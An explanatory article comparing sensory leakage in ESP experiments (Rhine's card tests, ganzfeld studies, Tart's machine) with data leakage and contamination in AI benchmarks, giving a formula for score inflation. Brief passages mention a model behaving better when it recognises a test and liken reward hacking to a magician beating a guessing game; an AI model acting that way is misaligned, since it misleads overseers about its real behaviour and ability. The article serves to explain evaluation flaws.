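# Sensory leakage in blinded tests, from ESP card experiments to AI benchmarks

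## What is sensory leakage, and how does it resemble a leak in an AI benchmark?

Sensory leakage occurs when the subject of an experiment in extrasensory perception (ESP), or the judge who scores it, receives information about a hidden target through the ordinary senses. ESP is the supposed ability to gain information without the senses, either from another mind (telepathy) or directly from an object (clairvoyance). Experimenters test for it by hiding something, asking the subject to name it and counting the hits. A high count is evidence of ESP only if the subject had no ordinary way to learn the answer. Robert T. Carroll's entry on sensory leakage in *The Skeptic's Dictionary* quotes Daryl Bem, a psychologist who has reported evidence for ESP, as counting leaks among "the most potentially fatal flaws in a psi study".

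AI benchmarks can have a similar problem. Testers ask a model a set of questions and report the percentage it answers correctly. If some of the answers reached the model beforehand, or if the form of a question gives its answer away, the percentage overstates the model's ability.

### A card test, and a pair of glasses

The best-known ESP tests used a pack of 25 cards, five for each of five symbols: a circle, a rectangle (a square in later packs), a plus sign, a star and a set of wavy lines. J. B. Rhine (1934) wrote in *Extra-Sensory Perception* that Karl Zener, a psychologist and colleague at Duke University, suggested most of the symbols.

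A telepathy test needs a sender and a subject. The experimenter shuffles the pack and puts it where the subject cannot see the faces. The sender takes the top card, looks at it and concentrates on the symbol. The subject names one of the five symbols, someone writes the call down, and the sender goes on to the next card. After 25 calls the experimenter compares the calls with the order of the cards. A subject with no information has one chance in five on each card and averages 5 hits in 25, the chance level. Single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 2, so one score of 7 means very little. In a clairvoyance test nobody looks at the card before the call. Rhine used this arrangement more often at first, with the pack face down on the table and the subject calling the top card.

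The psychologist Terence Hines, in *Pseudoscience and the Paranormal* (2003), pointed out a weakness in the version with a sender. He wrote that in many of the experiments, the cards stood face up behind a small wooden shield. The shield blocked the subject's direct view of the card, but the subject could sometimes see the symbol reflected in the sender's glasses. Removing the glasses would not fully solve the problem, because the sender's corneas also reflect.

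The idea of sensory leakage is older than the ESP card experiments. In 1886 the philosopher Henri Bergson wrote about hypnotised people who seemed able to read a book that the hypnotist held open four metres away. According to *Henri Bergson*, an article in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, Bergson suggested that hypnosis had sharpened their sight enough to make out the letters reflected in the hypnotist's eye.

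Rhine had considered sensory cues and thought they did not explain his results. In one series that answers the reflection theory fairly directly, a student named A. J. Linzmayer turned away while Rhine looked at each card behind a screen, with a motor running to drown out any unconscious whispering. The deviation Rhine gives implies roughly 57 hits in 120 cards, where guessing would yield 24. If Linzmayer did face away throughout, a reflection in a lens or cornea cannot explain that score, and a critic has to look for another channel, such as marks on the cards. Reflection shows how a leak can pass a barrier that looks adequate, but it does not account for all of Rhine's data and cannot apply where nobody looked at the card.

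### The same problem in a benchmark

A language model is a program that predicts words from other words. Its developers adjust a very large set of numbers until the program predicts well on a mass of text, called the training data. They then test the finished model with a benchmark. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a benchmark as a dataset of inputs and desired outputs for some task, together with a method of assessing performance. The inputs might be film reviews to label positive or negative, or school arithmetic problems. These questions make up the test set, which developers are supposed to keep out of the training data. The desired outputs form the answer key. If every question has four options, the chance level is 25%.

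Stoltz and colleagues use "leakage" for any feature of an evaluation that lets a model use information it should not have. Leakage is called contamination when the benchmark itself appears in the training data. Developers collect training text automatically and in such quantity that they cannot be sure what it contains, and much of it comes from the same public websites that benchmark authors use. Leakage also affects other kinds of models besides language models. A Princeton project, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, identifies it as a pervasive cause of machine learning results that other researchers cannot reproduce.

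Answers can leak earlier in an AI benchmark than in a card experiment. The order of a pack is set only when someone shuffles it, so a subject has to pick up the answers during the session, and reshuffling makes any earlier knowledge of the order useless. A published benchmark keeps the same questions and answer key for years, so a model can encounter the answers in training months before the test. It can also get them during the test, from a web browser if it has one or from the wording of the options.

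### What a blind can hide

Blinding a person or a model means withholding information that could bias their answers or judgments. Blinding takes several forms, and a test may use one without the others.

The wooden shield was meant to hide the answer from the test-taker. Keeping an answer key off the internet has the same purpose. For the same reason, The Skeptic's Dictionary says that the experimenter who shows a subject the possible targets should not know which one is right, so that the experimenter cannot give it away by a glance or a pause.

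A blind can also hide from the test-taker that a test is going on. ESP experimenters seldom attempt this, since a volunteer calling cards in a laboratory knows it is a test. It matters more with AI, especially in tests of how a model will behave rather than what it can do. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, even if it has never seen an answer key.

The judge must be blinded too. In some ESP experiments, the subject describes a picture or a place in free words, and a judge decides which of several candidates the description fits best, without knowing which one was the target in that session. Similarly, when a person or another model grades written answers from competing AI systems, the grader should not know which system wrote which answer. Even a perfect shield around the cards doesn't prevent biased scoring, because a scorer who knows the card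 and hears a mumbled call can still write it down as a hit.

### How much a leak adds

One small model serves for both fields. Let *a* be the share of items that the test-taker gets right by the ability under test, *n* the number of options, and *L* the share of items whose answers leak. Without a leak, the test-taker knows a share *a* and guesses the rest, getting one in *n* of those right, so the expected score is *a* + (1 − *a*)/*n*. With a leak, a share *L* of the items is right for certain and the others earn the leak-free score:

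expected accuracy = *L* + (1 − *L*) × [*a* + (1 − *a*)/*n*]

A card subject with no ESP (*a* = 0) who glimpses one card in ten (*L* = 0.1) in a test with five symbols would have an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which raises the mean from 5 hits in 25 to 7. Similarly, a model that can answer 40% of the questions on a four-option benchmark without guessing or a leak, and guesses the rest, would have a leak-free score of 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 55%. If 20% of the questions leak, the score becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 64%.

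The gain in each case is *L* times the share of items the test-taker would otherwise have missed, so the same leak raises a high score less than a low one.

The formula assumes that a test-taker always benefits from a leaked answer, but a subject may misread a dim reflection, and a model may fail to reproduce a solution from its training data. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) divided the test problems of APPS, a programming benchmark, into leaked and unleaked sets and ran three sizes of the code-writing model StarCoder on both. The models did significantly better on the leaked problems but still fell short of a perfect score, perhaps because the solutions are too complex to memorise whole. Multiplying *L* by the probability that a test-taker uses a leaked answer corrects the formula.

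A second assumption, that leaks fall alike on questions the model could already answer and those it could not, can matter more. If the leaked fifth of the benchmark consists entirely of questions the model could answer anyway, the score stays at 55%. If it consists entirely of questions the model could not answer, the score reaches 70%. Counting the leaked questions is therefore not enough to work out the inflation.

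### The missing baseline

Subtract the expected accuracy from 1 and the formula takes a simpler form:

expected share wrong = (1 − *L*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − 1/*n*)

Ability and leakage enter in exactly the same way. Swap their values and the score does not change. On a four-option benchmark, each of the following combinations gives 64%:

| Real ability (*a*) | Share leaked (*L*) | Score without the leak | Score with the leak |
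|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0 | 64% | 64% |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 55% | 64% |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 40% | 64% |
| 0 | 0.52 | 25% | 64% |

ESP tests differ most clearly from AI benchmarks on this point. If there is no ESP, then *a* is zero, the leak-free score is the chance level, and the size of the leak can be calculated from the number of hits. Hubert Pearce, a divinity student and one of Rhine's best subjects, made 869 hits in 2,250 clairvoyance trials, or 9.7 per pack. If *a* is zero, some ordinary channel would have had to supply about 23% of the answers, or just under six cards in each pack. A sceptic can then ask whether any channel could have supplied that many.

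Nobody can do the same calculation for a language model, because its score without the leak is unknown. Models have real abilities, often large ones, and the benchmark is meant to measure them. A score of 64% by itself therefore can't show which row of the table is correct. A parapsychologist who thinks that *a* may be above zero faces the same ambiguity with the cards. Unlike the benchmark's author, though, the parapsychologist has a baseline that believers and sceptics agree on, the score expected from guessing alone, and any lasting excess over it needs an explanation.

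### What a tiny p-value rules out

Researchers usually express that excess as a p-value, the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the subject were only guessing. A very small p-value is a good reason to reject guessing as the explanation, but it doesn't help researchers choose among the other explanations.

The subject who glimpses one card in ten has an expected score of 7 on a single pack, one standard deviation above chance, which could easily be luck. Over a hundred packs, the same leak gives an expected 700 hits, compared with 500 from guessing. The standard deviation is now 20, so the excess is ten standard deviations and the p-value is below 10⁻²⁰. Real ESP on one card in ten would give the same expected score, so running more packs of the same kind could never show which explanation is right.

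Rhine understood that chance was only the first explanation to exclude. *Extra-Sensory Perception* uses statistics to rule it out, then discusses fraud, incompetence, unconscious sensory perception and rational inference separately. Rhine also ran a control on a thousand of Pearce's calls, which had scored 386 hits against the intended cards. Rhine cut the same packs and checked the calls against the new order, and the hits fell to 204, close to the 200 that chance predicts. This confirms the chance level but cannot distinguish ESP from leakage, because cutting the pack breaks the link between call and card whether ESP or leakage produced it.

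Rhine rejected each rival explanation separately and declined to discuss combinations, because he held that the evidence had completely eliminated every one. That claim needs strong evidence, since *L* is a total over all channels and different channels could have operated in different series. A tester can identify a channel by closing it, leaving the rest of the test unchanged and seeing whether the score falls.

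The p-value hardly matters on a benchmark, because no one supposed that the model was guessing. A score of 64% on a thousand four-option questions, for example, is about 28 standard deviations above chance.

### Earlier versions of the comparison

This section compares card tests with benchmarks only to explain leakage. Reflections in a sender's glasses are not evidence that any model has seen an answer key, and the real abilities of models are not evidence for ESP.

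Turing (1950) discussed ESP when he proposed the imitation game as a test of machine intelligence. In the game, an interrogator questions a human and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing, who found the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming", imagined a telepathic human naming the suits of cards in the interrogator's hand and getting 130 right out of 400, while the computer guessed and got 104. The interrogator would then identify the human for a reason unrelated to intelligence. Turing compared this to a competitor listening with an ear to the wall, and proposed putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room". In this example ESP is the leak, whereas in Rhine's experiments it was the ability being tested. By the formula above, a person without telepathy who glimpsed one card in ten would also average 130.

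In Mind Matters' *The Large Language Model (LLM) “Superpower” Illusion Dies Hard* (2025), the economist Gary Smith likened faith in language models to Rhine's faith in ESP, but his comparison is about believers' confirmation bias, not how tests are built. *Hacking Smartphone ESP Apps*, by the essayist Gwern, is much closer. It lists ways a magician could beat a square-guessing game on someone else's phone, including using reflections, spotting slight differences of tint and having an accomplice watch the screen. Gwern explicitly compares the magician to an AI model engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The magician is looking for the leak, but a card subject who glimpses a symbol in a lens may not notice where the answer came from, and a model can absorb an answer key in training because its developers failed to filter it out.

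## How did answers reach the subjects in ESP experiments?

Critics have proposed many ordinary routes by which answers could have reached the subjects of ESP experiments, but they have proved few of them. Holding a card up to a lamp is enough to show that it is legible from the back, but it is much harder to show that a particular subject read the cards in a particular series, because experimenters usually kept little from the sessions except score sheets. Critics could therefore often show only that a route was open. Parapsychologists reply that an open route doesn't explain a result unless someone used it, and that their best experiments left none open.

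### Printed cards and whispering senders

When companies began to print ESP cards in the 1930s, the symbols showed through in certain lighting, so a person could read the cards from behind. The parapsychologists K. Ramakrishna Rao and John Palmer, in *The anomaly called psi* (1987), credit the discovery to several psychologists, among them Skinner in 1937 and Wolfle and J. L. Kennedy in 1938. Jonathan C. Smith, in *Pseudoscience and Extraordinary Claims of the Paranormal* (2009), adds that the symbols left slight indentations on the backs.

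Rhine answered that his original experiments used hand-printed cards without this defect, and that in his more formal experiments screens kept the cards out of sight. The commercial cards were certainly faulty, but the fault cannot explain the scores Rhine had already published from hand-printed packs. It could have raised later scores wherever the cards lay in view. Time's *Unconscious Whispering* reported that some of Rhine's experiments had no screen, so a leak in those sessions is possible but not proven.

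Kennedy, who held a post in psychic research at Stanford University, also investigated the sender's voice. He suspected that a sender who concentrates hard on a symbol may unknowingly move the lips or change breathing rhythm. According to Time, he hid a six-foot parabolic reflector near the sender to direct any sound toward a blindfolded subject, whose own similar reflector focused it on the ears. The subjects scored far above chance when Kennedy told the senders to imagine shouting the symbol, and their scores fell to chance when he left out the instruction.

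Kennedy had shown that a sender can give answers away by whispering without meaning to. But the effect required two large reflectors and an instruction to shout mentally, and ordinary concentration produced nothing. The experiment therefore does not show that Rhine's senders whispered. Neither whispering nor the sender's face, another cue on Smith's list, can explain clairvoyance tests, which have no sender.

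### A record in a participant's hands

Distance kept subjects from overhearing or seeing the sender, but answers could still leak through the handling of the records. Frances May Turner and Sarah Ownbey took part in a telepathy test with the sender at Duke and the subject 250 miles away. Rhine was supposed to receive both the sender's list of cards and the subject's list of calls. The scores were very high, but John Sladek recounted in *The New Apocrypha* (1974) that the subject had sent her calls to the sender instead of to Rhine. The sender could then have written a list of cards to match. When the pair repeated the test and Rhine received both lists, the scores dropped to average.

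In this case, the subject's answers would have reached the person who wrote the answer key, whereas a glimpsed card gives the answer to the subject. The repeat closed that channel and the score fell, but this doesn't prove that anyone altered a list. Scores often fell over time in ESP research, and the psychologist Ray Hyman (1994) notes in *Anomaly or Artifact?* that parapsychologists once regarded such declines as characteristic of ESP. Hyman was the most persistent critic of the experiments that replaced card guessing.

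### Handled pictures in the ganzfeld

From the 1970s, many parapsychologists turned to ganzfeld (German for "whole field") experiments. The subject reclines under a red light with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and headphones playing white noise. In another room, a sender looks at a randomly selected picture. The subject describes whatever images come to mind, usually for about 30 minutes, then picks which of four pictures fits them best. Random guessing would identify the sender's picture 25% of the time.

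The ganzfeld procedure shuts out most sights and sounds for half an hour, so the main risk of leakage comes afterwards, when the subject tries to pick the sender's picture from a set of four. In some early studies, that set included the same copy the sender had held. *Does Psi Exist?* (Bem and Honorton, 1994) lists fingerprints, smudges and differences in temperature as cues that could distinguish it from the three decoys. Giving the subject a duplicate set prevents this, because the subject never sees the sender's copy.

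In 1985 Hyman published a review of 42 ganzfeld studies. He sorted their flaws into twelve categories. Six were statistical, and the other six concerned procedure, including randomisation, documentation, security and sensory leakage. He found at least one flaw in every study. The National Academies' *Paranormal Phenomena*, a chapter of a 1988 report on techniques of interest to the US Army, gives these counts:

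| Flaw | Studies (of 42) |
|---|---|
| Several analyses of the same data, which raises the chance of a lucky "success" | 39 |
| Poor randomisation of targets, such as shuffling by hand, or none | 15 |
| Too little information to judge the randomisation | 16 |
| The subject judged the same picture the sender had handled | 23 |
| Statistical errors | 12 |

The chapter is not an independent check on Hyman. The statistician Jessica Utts pointed out that he chaired the subcommittee that wrote it and that the subcommittee included no parapsychologists.

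Charles Honorton, who had helped invent the ganzfeld test, replied in the same journal. He accepted that multiple analysis was a problem and removed it by applying one measure, the proportion of first-choice hits, to all 28 studies that reported it. Bem and Honorton write that 23 of the 28 scored above chance, 12 of them significantly, when chance alone would produce one or two significant results. The combined p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Honorton disputed some of the flaws Hyman alleged and argued that those he accepted were too weak to account for the hits.

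He argued that if smudged pictures produced the hits, studies that used the sender's own copy should have scored higher than studies with duplicates. Hyman and Honorton each rated the studies separately for security against sensory leakage, and neither found a correlation with the results. This is good evidence that handling marks don't explain the results in general, but weaker evidence against a small contribution, because the studies were few, often small, and differed in many other ways. By the formula in the previous section, a leak in only about one session in nine would produce a hit rate of 33%.

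Charles Akers, a former parapsychologist, used a stricter definition of a flaw. In 1984 he examined 54 ESP experiments with significant results and counted a flaw only if he thought it could have produced the result by itself. According to the National Academies, he found sensory leakage in 22 of the experiments, opportunities for subjects to cheat in 12 and recording errors in 10. Eight had no flaw of any type, though he thought none of them ideal. Akers did not observe the sessions, so these counts are his judgments of what could have happened.

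### What Hyman and Honorton agreed

In 1986 the two men published a joint statement. They agreed that the ganzfeld studies showed an overall effect that neither selective reporting nor multiple analysis could reasonably explain, but they still disagreed about how far it was evidence for ESP. According to the National Academies, they also agreed that the existing studies were insufficient to show either that ESP exists or that flaws had produced the results. Wiseman, Smith and Kornbrot report in *Assessing Possible Sender-to-Experimenter Acoustic Leakage in the PRL Autoganzfeld* (1996) that the two men left the verdict to later studies, which a wider group of researchers would have to run under stricter rules.

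Hyman gave up the claim that statistical malpractice alone could explain the hits, and Honorton accepted that the hits did not settle the question. They also agreed on rules for randomisation, security and documentation in future work.

### Sound in the automated ganzfeld

Honorton's laboratory in Princeton had meanwhile built an automated version of the test, which it ran from 1983 to 1989. A computer selected the target from 160 moving and still video clips, arranged in 40 sets of four, and nobody handed a picture to the subject. Excluding one series that used a single set throughout, the experiments produced 106 hits in 329 sessions, or 32%. Hyman praised the design and said it eliminated most of the earlier flaws.

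Wiseman and colleagues found that, despite the automation, information could have reached the subject through the experimenter. The subject sat in a purpose-built soundproof chamber, but the experimenter sat outside it, about 12 feet from the sender's room. The sender could hear the subject's descriptions over headphones and might exclaim or stamp at a good match. Before the judging, the experimenter read the descriptions back to the subject, and in 165 sessions also helped compare them with the clips. An experimenter who had half-heard a noise from the sender could therefore have influenced the subject's choice without realising it.

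Rick Berger, one of the original experimenters, confirmed that during early testing the experimenter could sometimes hear the sender. The laboratory then lined the sender's room with acoustic foam and flashed the word "silently" on the sender's screen. The manufacturer told Wiseman and colleagues that the foam was designed to reduce echoes inside a room, not to keep sound from escaping. But Berger remembered people yelling in the room while a meter outside gave no reading.

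By then the laboratory had closed, and nobody could say exactly how the walls were built. Wiseman and colleagues estimated that a jubilant "yes" would have reached the experimenter at between −1 and 36 decibels, against 50 to 70 decibels of noise from the headphones and equipment. Under the assumptions most favourable to a leak, the sound was 14 to 29 decibels below the noise, and some disputed experiments report unconscious hearing of sounds down to about 30 decibels below noise. Under the least favourable assumptions, it was far too faint to detect. The leak was therefore possible, but nobody can show that it occurred because the senders were not recorded.

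### Clips that were targets more than once

A sound from the sender's room should have helped as much the first time a clip was the target as the fifth. Hyman found a different pattern when he grouped the sessions by how often their target clip served as a target in the whole experiment:

| Times the clip was the target | Clips | Sessions | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
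| 2 | 45 | 90 | 25 | 28% |
| 3 | 14 | 42 | 16 | 38% |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 20 | 29% |
| 5 | 11 | 55 | 19 | 35% |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 75% |

The total is 330 because the data still contained one duplicate record. The upward trend was statistically significant (p = 0.013). In a 2007 book chapter, Hyman gave the figures as 25% for clips used once, 28% for twice, 38% for three times and 52% for six or more. His summary makes the rise look smoother than it was because it omits the drop to 29% at four uses. The 52% also comes from 27 sessions with only four different clips, so it would be high without any leak if subjects simply liked two of those four.

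Comparing first and later uses gives firmer evidence because it includes every clip. The first time a clip was the target, subjects picked it in 22% or 23% of sessions, slightly below chance. When it was the target again, they picked it in 39% of sessions.

In the 2007 chapter, Hyman suggested worn videotape as the cause. A tape can lose quality each time it plays. The sender watched the target repeatedly, so if the subject later saw the same copy, a clip that had often been the target might look or sound worse than the three decoys. The subject could pick it for that reason, perhaps without realizing it. This would be the videotape version of the smudged picture. Hyman called the explanation plausible and complained that parapsychologists had not taken the pattern seriously.

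One reason to doubt that tape wear explains the higher hit rates on reused clips is that the rate rose mainly when the experimenter prompted the subject during judging. In those sessions, it rose from 14% on a clip's first use to about 45% on later uses. Without prompting, it rose only from 29% to 33%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups watched the same tapes, so wear could account for this pattern only if the experimenters were the ones who noticed it.

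The other difficulty is that a worn clip is still worn when it is a decoy, so it should attract wrong choices as well as right ones.

Bem (1994) had already made a relevant calculation in *Response to Hyman*, in answer to Hyman's earlier suspicion that faulty randomisation had favoured popular clips. For each set, he calculated the number of hits expected if subjects preferred some of the four clips to others but had no information about the target. Correcting for this lowered the average hit rate across the sets only from 31.5% to 30.7%. A steady preference for worn clips should have lowered it more.

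Bem also objected that Hyman had found the pattern by searching the data without a prior hypothesis, a practice for which Hyman had criticised parapsychologists. By the time a clip was reused, the experimenters had more practice and the laboratory was testing more of the subjects it considered talented. Only eight subjects saw the same set twice, and none did better the second time.

Bierman and colleagues (1998), in *Notes on random target selection*, returned to the uneven use of targets, pointing out that even a sound random procedure can produce a sequence that happens to match subjects' preferences, and that researchers can correct the expected hit rate afterwards. This again addresses preference but leaves out the condition of the tapes. The difference between first and later uses remains unexplained. Worn tape is a possible cause, but it fits the details rather poorly.

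### Cards and subject in separate buildings

Rhine's defenders had an older experiment that seemed to exclude every sensory cue. From August 1933 to March 1934, his assistant J. G. Pratt tested Hubert Pearce, the divinity student, at a distance. Martin Gardner (1966) describes the procedure in The New York Review of Books. The two men synchronised their watches in Pratt's office, and Pearce walked across the campus to a cubicle in the library. At the agreed time, Pratt took the top card and laid it face down for one minute without looking at it, then took the next. After 50 cards, Pratt turned them over and made two copies of their order, one of which went to Rhine in a sealed envelope. Pearce also made two copies of his calls and delivered one to Rhine.

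Over 37 sessions, usually of two packs each, Pearce averaged 7.5 hits per pack, according to John Palmer's review *Extrasensory Perception: Research Findings*. That amounts to roughly 555 hits in 1,850 trials, where chance would give 370. Palmer puts the probability of scoring this well by luck below 10⁻²². Pearce could not see the cards, and there was no sender who could have given them away. Copying mistakes could not easily have added 185 hits, because Rhine held a record from each side.

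If there is no ESP, something else must have supplied Pearce with about one answer in eight, or three cards per pack. His score was still lower than the 9.7 per pack he had achieved in the earlier clairvoyance trials. A decline would be expected if some of the earlier hits had come from sensory cues, but a parapsychologist could equally attribute it to the distance or the tedious procedure.

Rhine used the series to answer critics who said that scores fell as controls improved. The later Pratt-Woodruff experiment, which Rhine considered exceptionally well controlled, supported their criticism. According to a 1984 article from the Center for Inquiry, only one of the experiment's 32 subjects scored highly, and the group made one extra hit in every 200 trials. A leak of one answer in 160 would be enough to produce that excess.

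### Hansel's objection and Pratt's answer

In *ESP: A Scientific Evaluation* (1966), the psychologist C. E. M. Hansel argued that the design allowed Pearce to cheat by leaving the library, though he did not claim that Pearce had done so. Nobody watched Pearce there, and he knew Pratt's timetable. He could have returned to Pratt's building, hidden in a room across the corridor and looked through two windows as Pratt turned the cards over to list them. Hansel tried something similar at Duke. He asked a member of Rhine's staff to go through a pack, then stood on a chair, looked through a crack above the door and scored 22 out of 25.

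Pratt replied in The New York Review of Books that Hansel's floor plan, which Hansel described as not to scale, put the windows in the wrong places, and that nobody could have seen the cards from across the corridor. Gardner answered that Pearce or an accomplice could instead have stood on a chair in the corridor and looked through the window above Pratt's door.

In a second exchange in The New York Review of Books, Pratt asked how Gardner knew the door had such a window, and ridiculed the idea of a man peeking day after day in a busy corridor. He added that Hansel's demonstration took place in a different room with a temporary partition, because Pratt's own door had no crack above it. Gardner believed more than half the tests had taken place in the evening, when the corridors would have been almost empty. He also noted that one of Pratt's two offices had a clear window onto the corridor,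 with its lower edge five feet ten inches from the floor, and that Pratt had left it uncovered.

Pratt therefore had a good answer to the route that Hansel drew, but not to the general objection. An assistant in the library or a sheet of paper over the window would have made cheating much harder. Hansel, however, had no witness who saw Pearce leave the library and no altered record. *ESP: A Scientific Evaluation*, a letter in the debate over Hansel's book, accepted that there had been few outstanding subjects like Pearce, but objected that Hansel had examined only them and ignored other kinds of evidence, such as small deviations from chance in unselected people.

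### Accident and fraud

Whether a leak was accidental or fraudulent is a separate question from how the answer reached the subject. The British parapsychologist S. G. Soal tested two Welsh schoolboys, Glyn and Ieuan Jones, who according to Gardner were repeatedly caught signalling to each other with visual and auditory codes. Their signals travelled through the senses, like Kennedy's whispers, but were deliberate. Soal himself came under suspicion over his earlier tests with the photographer Basil Shackleton. An assistant reported seeing him alter the figures, and Betty Markwick later established from the records that someone had manipulated the data, which a screen or soundproof room could not have prevented.

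Sometimes the available evidence is not enough to tell error from fraud. In 1979 the psychologist Susan Blackmore visited the Cambridge laboratory of Carl Sargent, one of the most successful ganzfeld researchers, and watched 13 sessions, six of which were hits. According to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Ganzfeld ESP*, she concluded that the design effectively ruled out sensory leakage but found mistakes in the randomisation, including envelopes without the right selection cards. Sargent rejected her accusations but did not cooperate in further investigation, and he later left the field. His nine studies made up a considerable part of the ganzfeld evidence, so the question matters beyond his laboratory.

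Rao and Palmer argue that critics can take the suspicion of fraud too far. Nobody can prove that an experiment was free of fraud, so no result could refute a critic who always prefers fraud to ESP as the explanation. Their argument is fair against a critic who offers only the possibility of fraud, but it has less force when the experimenters neglected a simple precaution, as Pratt did.

Rao and Palmer used as their own example not Pearce but a set of experiments that the physicist Helmut Schmidt published in 1969, using a machine with four buttons and four lamps. The subject pressed a button to predict which lamp would light, and a radioactive source then determined the lamp. No answer existed for anyone to see, hear or whisper when the subject guessed. The machine also recorded the results. In the first experiment, three subjects made 16,458 hits in 63,066 trials, about 690 more than expected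 by chance. The hit rate was only 26.1% against 25%, but with so many trials the p-value was below 2 × 10⁻⁹. Rao and Palmer concluded that sensory cues, machine bias, cheating by subjects and experimental error could not reasonably explain the results.

Hansel objected that Schmidt had not fixed the exact number of trials in advance and that there were no controls on the experimenter. Rao and Palmer replied that the first fault was too small to explain such a significant result, and that Schmidt had corrected it in later experiments. They conceded that Schmidt could have faked his data. But in 1986 he published another experiment, this time testing whether subjects could influence random events, in which two researchers at another university held part of the information. The result was again significant, and neither Schmidt nor the two researchers could have faked it without the other side's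 help.

Hyman questioned the random generator. Schmidt had tested it over long runs, but it might still have favoured certain lamps for short periods. Schmidt said he had made many more tests than he published. If the generator did favour some lamps for short periods, a subject who saw each lamp light could have learned to guess a little better than chance without advance information about the next lamp.

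## How much can order, feedback and guessing habits add to a score?

A subject who never sees a hidden card can still beat chance by learning how earlier guesses turned out. ESP experimenters often give this feedback on purpose, hoping subjects will learn from their hits, and sometimes they give it without noticing. In a pack with five cards of each symbol, every card revealed changes the odds for the rest, so a subject who has seen four stars knows that only one is left.

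### Counting cards

Persi Diaconis, a statistician and professional magician, and the mathematician Ronald Graham analysed the problem in The Annals of Statistics in 1981. Diaconis and Graham gave the average score that a subject without ESP can expect from a 25-card pack by making the best use of the feedback:

| Feedback after each guess | Expected hits |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Right or wrong | 6.63 |
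| The card itself | 8.65 |

Without feedback, no system of guessing changes the average. Calling "star" 25 times gives exactly five hits, and any other sequence of calls gives five on average. A subject who sees each card after guessing does best by always naming the symbol with the most cards left. By the formula in the first section, a subject without feedback would have to glimpse about 18% of the cards to average 8.65 hits, and about 8% to average 6.63.

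A pack of two circles and two stars is small enough to work through by hand. Guessing without feedback gives two hits on average. If the experimenter says "right" or "wrong" after each guess, the answer reveals the card, because there are only two symbols.

1. The first guess has a 1/2 chance of being right.
2. Three cards remain, two of one symbol and one of the other. Naming the commoner symbol succeeds with probability 2/3.
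3. If the second guess was right, one card of each symbol remains. The third guess has a 1/2 chance and the fourth is certain, which adds 1.5 hits.
4. If the second guess was wrong, the last two cards are alike and the subject knows what they are, which adds 2 hits.

The expected total is 1/2 + 2/3 + (2/3 × 1.5) + (1/3 × 2) ≈ 2.83. For a pack with *m* cards of each of two symbols, *Extremal Expectations in Card Guessing with Partial Feedback* (Luo, 2026) gives the general formula *m* + ½[4ᵐ/C(2*m*, *m*) − 1], where C(2*m*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* cards from 2*m*.

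With five symbols, "wrong" no longer reveals which card has gone, and the problem becomes much harder. Naming the most likely symbol every time is not quite the best strategy, because each guess also affects what the subject will learn. A large computer of the 1970s took about 15 hours to find the figure of 6.63. A human subject can come close with much less effort. Calling one symbol until all five of its cards have turned up, then switching to a second, averages about 5.8 hits. *Guessing about Guessing* (Diaconis, Graham and Spiro, 2020) gives a counting rule that averages 6.61. For each symbol, the subject takes the number of its cards not yet hit, adds 0.35 for every wrong guess of that symbol, and names the symbol with the highest total. Wrong guesses raise a symbol's total because they make it more likely that its cards are still in the pack.

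Diaconis and colleagues also write that no long-term ESP subject scored above 6.63, which would make card counting a possible explanation for every long series. Rhine's published figures for Pearce contradict that limit. Pearce averaged 9.7 hits per pack in the clairvoyance trials, more than a perfect card counter who saw each card after guessing it could expect. He also averaged 7.5 in the distance series, with no feedback during the sessions, so a sceptic needs another explanation for his scores.

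### Skill scoring

Feedback does not make an experiment worthless, but it does change the baseline. Diaconis and Graham proposed a correction called skill scoring:

*S* = Σ (*Z*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

*Z*ᵢ is 1 if guess *i* is a hit and 0 if it is a miss. *p*ᵢ is the probability that this guess would be right without ESP, given everything the subject has learned so far. A subject without ESP has an expected *S* of zero, whatever the guessing strategy.

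Their example is a shuffled pack of ten red and ten black cards. The subject hears "right" or "wrong" after each guess and makes 14 hits. The odds change as cards are used up, so it is naive to treat the guesses as 20 coin tosses, which would give a probability of .058 for 14 or more hits, close to the conventional threshold of .05. The subject first calls black and is right, which leaves nine black cards among 19, so a second call of black has a 9/19 probability of being right. By the last trial the subject can work out that the remaining card is black, so the probability of a hit is 1 and the hit is no evidence of ESP.

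The 20 probabilities add up to 11.05, so *S* = 14 − 11.05 = 2.95. The standard deviation of *S* is about √(20/4), or 2.24, so the result is 1.32 standard deviations above zero, with a p-value of about .09. In the naive analysis, the same 14 hits are 1.79 standard deviations above the baseline of 10.

An experimenter could instead compare the 14 hits with the 12.3 that the best strategy would average, but that would be unfair to a subject who had real ESP and ignored the feedback. Skill scoring avoids this by using the guesses the subject actually made. Its drawback is that the feedback may reveal the remaining cards late in the pack, and then even a subject with ESP can add nothing to the score.

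Diaconis, in *Statistical Problems in ESP Research* (1978), pointed out that a sender within sight or earshot might unconsciously show whether the last guess was right. Skill scoring can correct for that leak, but no statistical analysis can correct the data if the sender's behaviour also hints at the current card.

### Tart's ten digits

Choosing each target independently, instead of dealing from a fixed pack, makes card counting useless. The parapsychologist Charles Tart did this with a machine he hoped would train people to use ESP. An electronic generator picked one of ten playing cards, ace to ten. A sender in another room watched the subject's hand on a television screen and tried to guide it to the right card. After each choice, a light showed the subject the correct answer. Ten subjects made 722 hits in 5,000 trials, more than ten standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance.

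In 1977 The New York Review of Books printed a letter from three mathematicians at Tart's own university, Aaron Goldman, Sherman Stein and Howard Weiner, who had asked him for the raw data. They noticed that the generator rarely produced the same digit twice in a row. There should have been about 500 repeats in 5,000 trials, but there were only 193. When they tested the generator by pressing its button every three seconds, repeats appeared at the normal rate. When they waited 90 seconds between presses, closer to the pace of the experiment, repeats became rare again.

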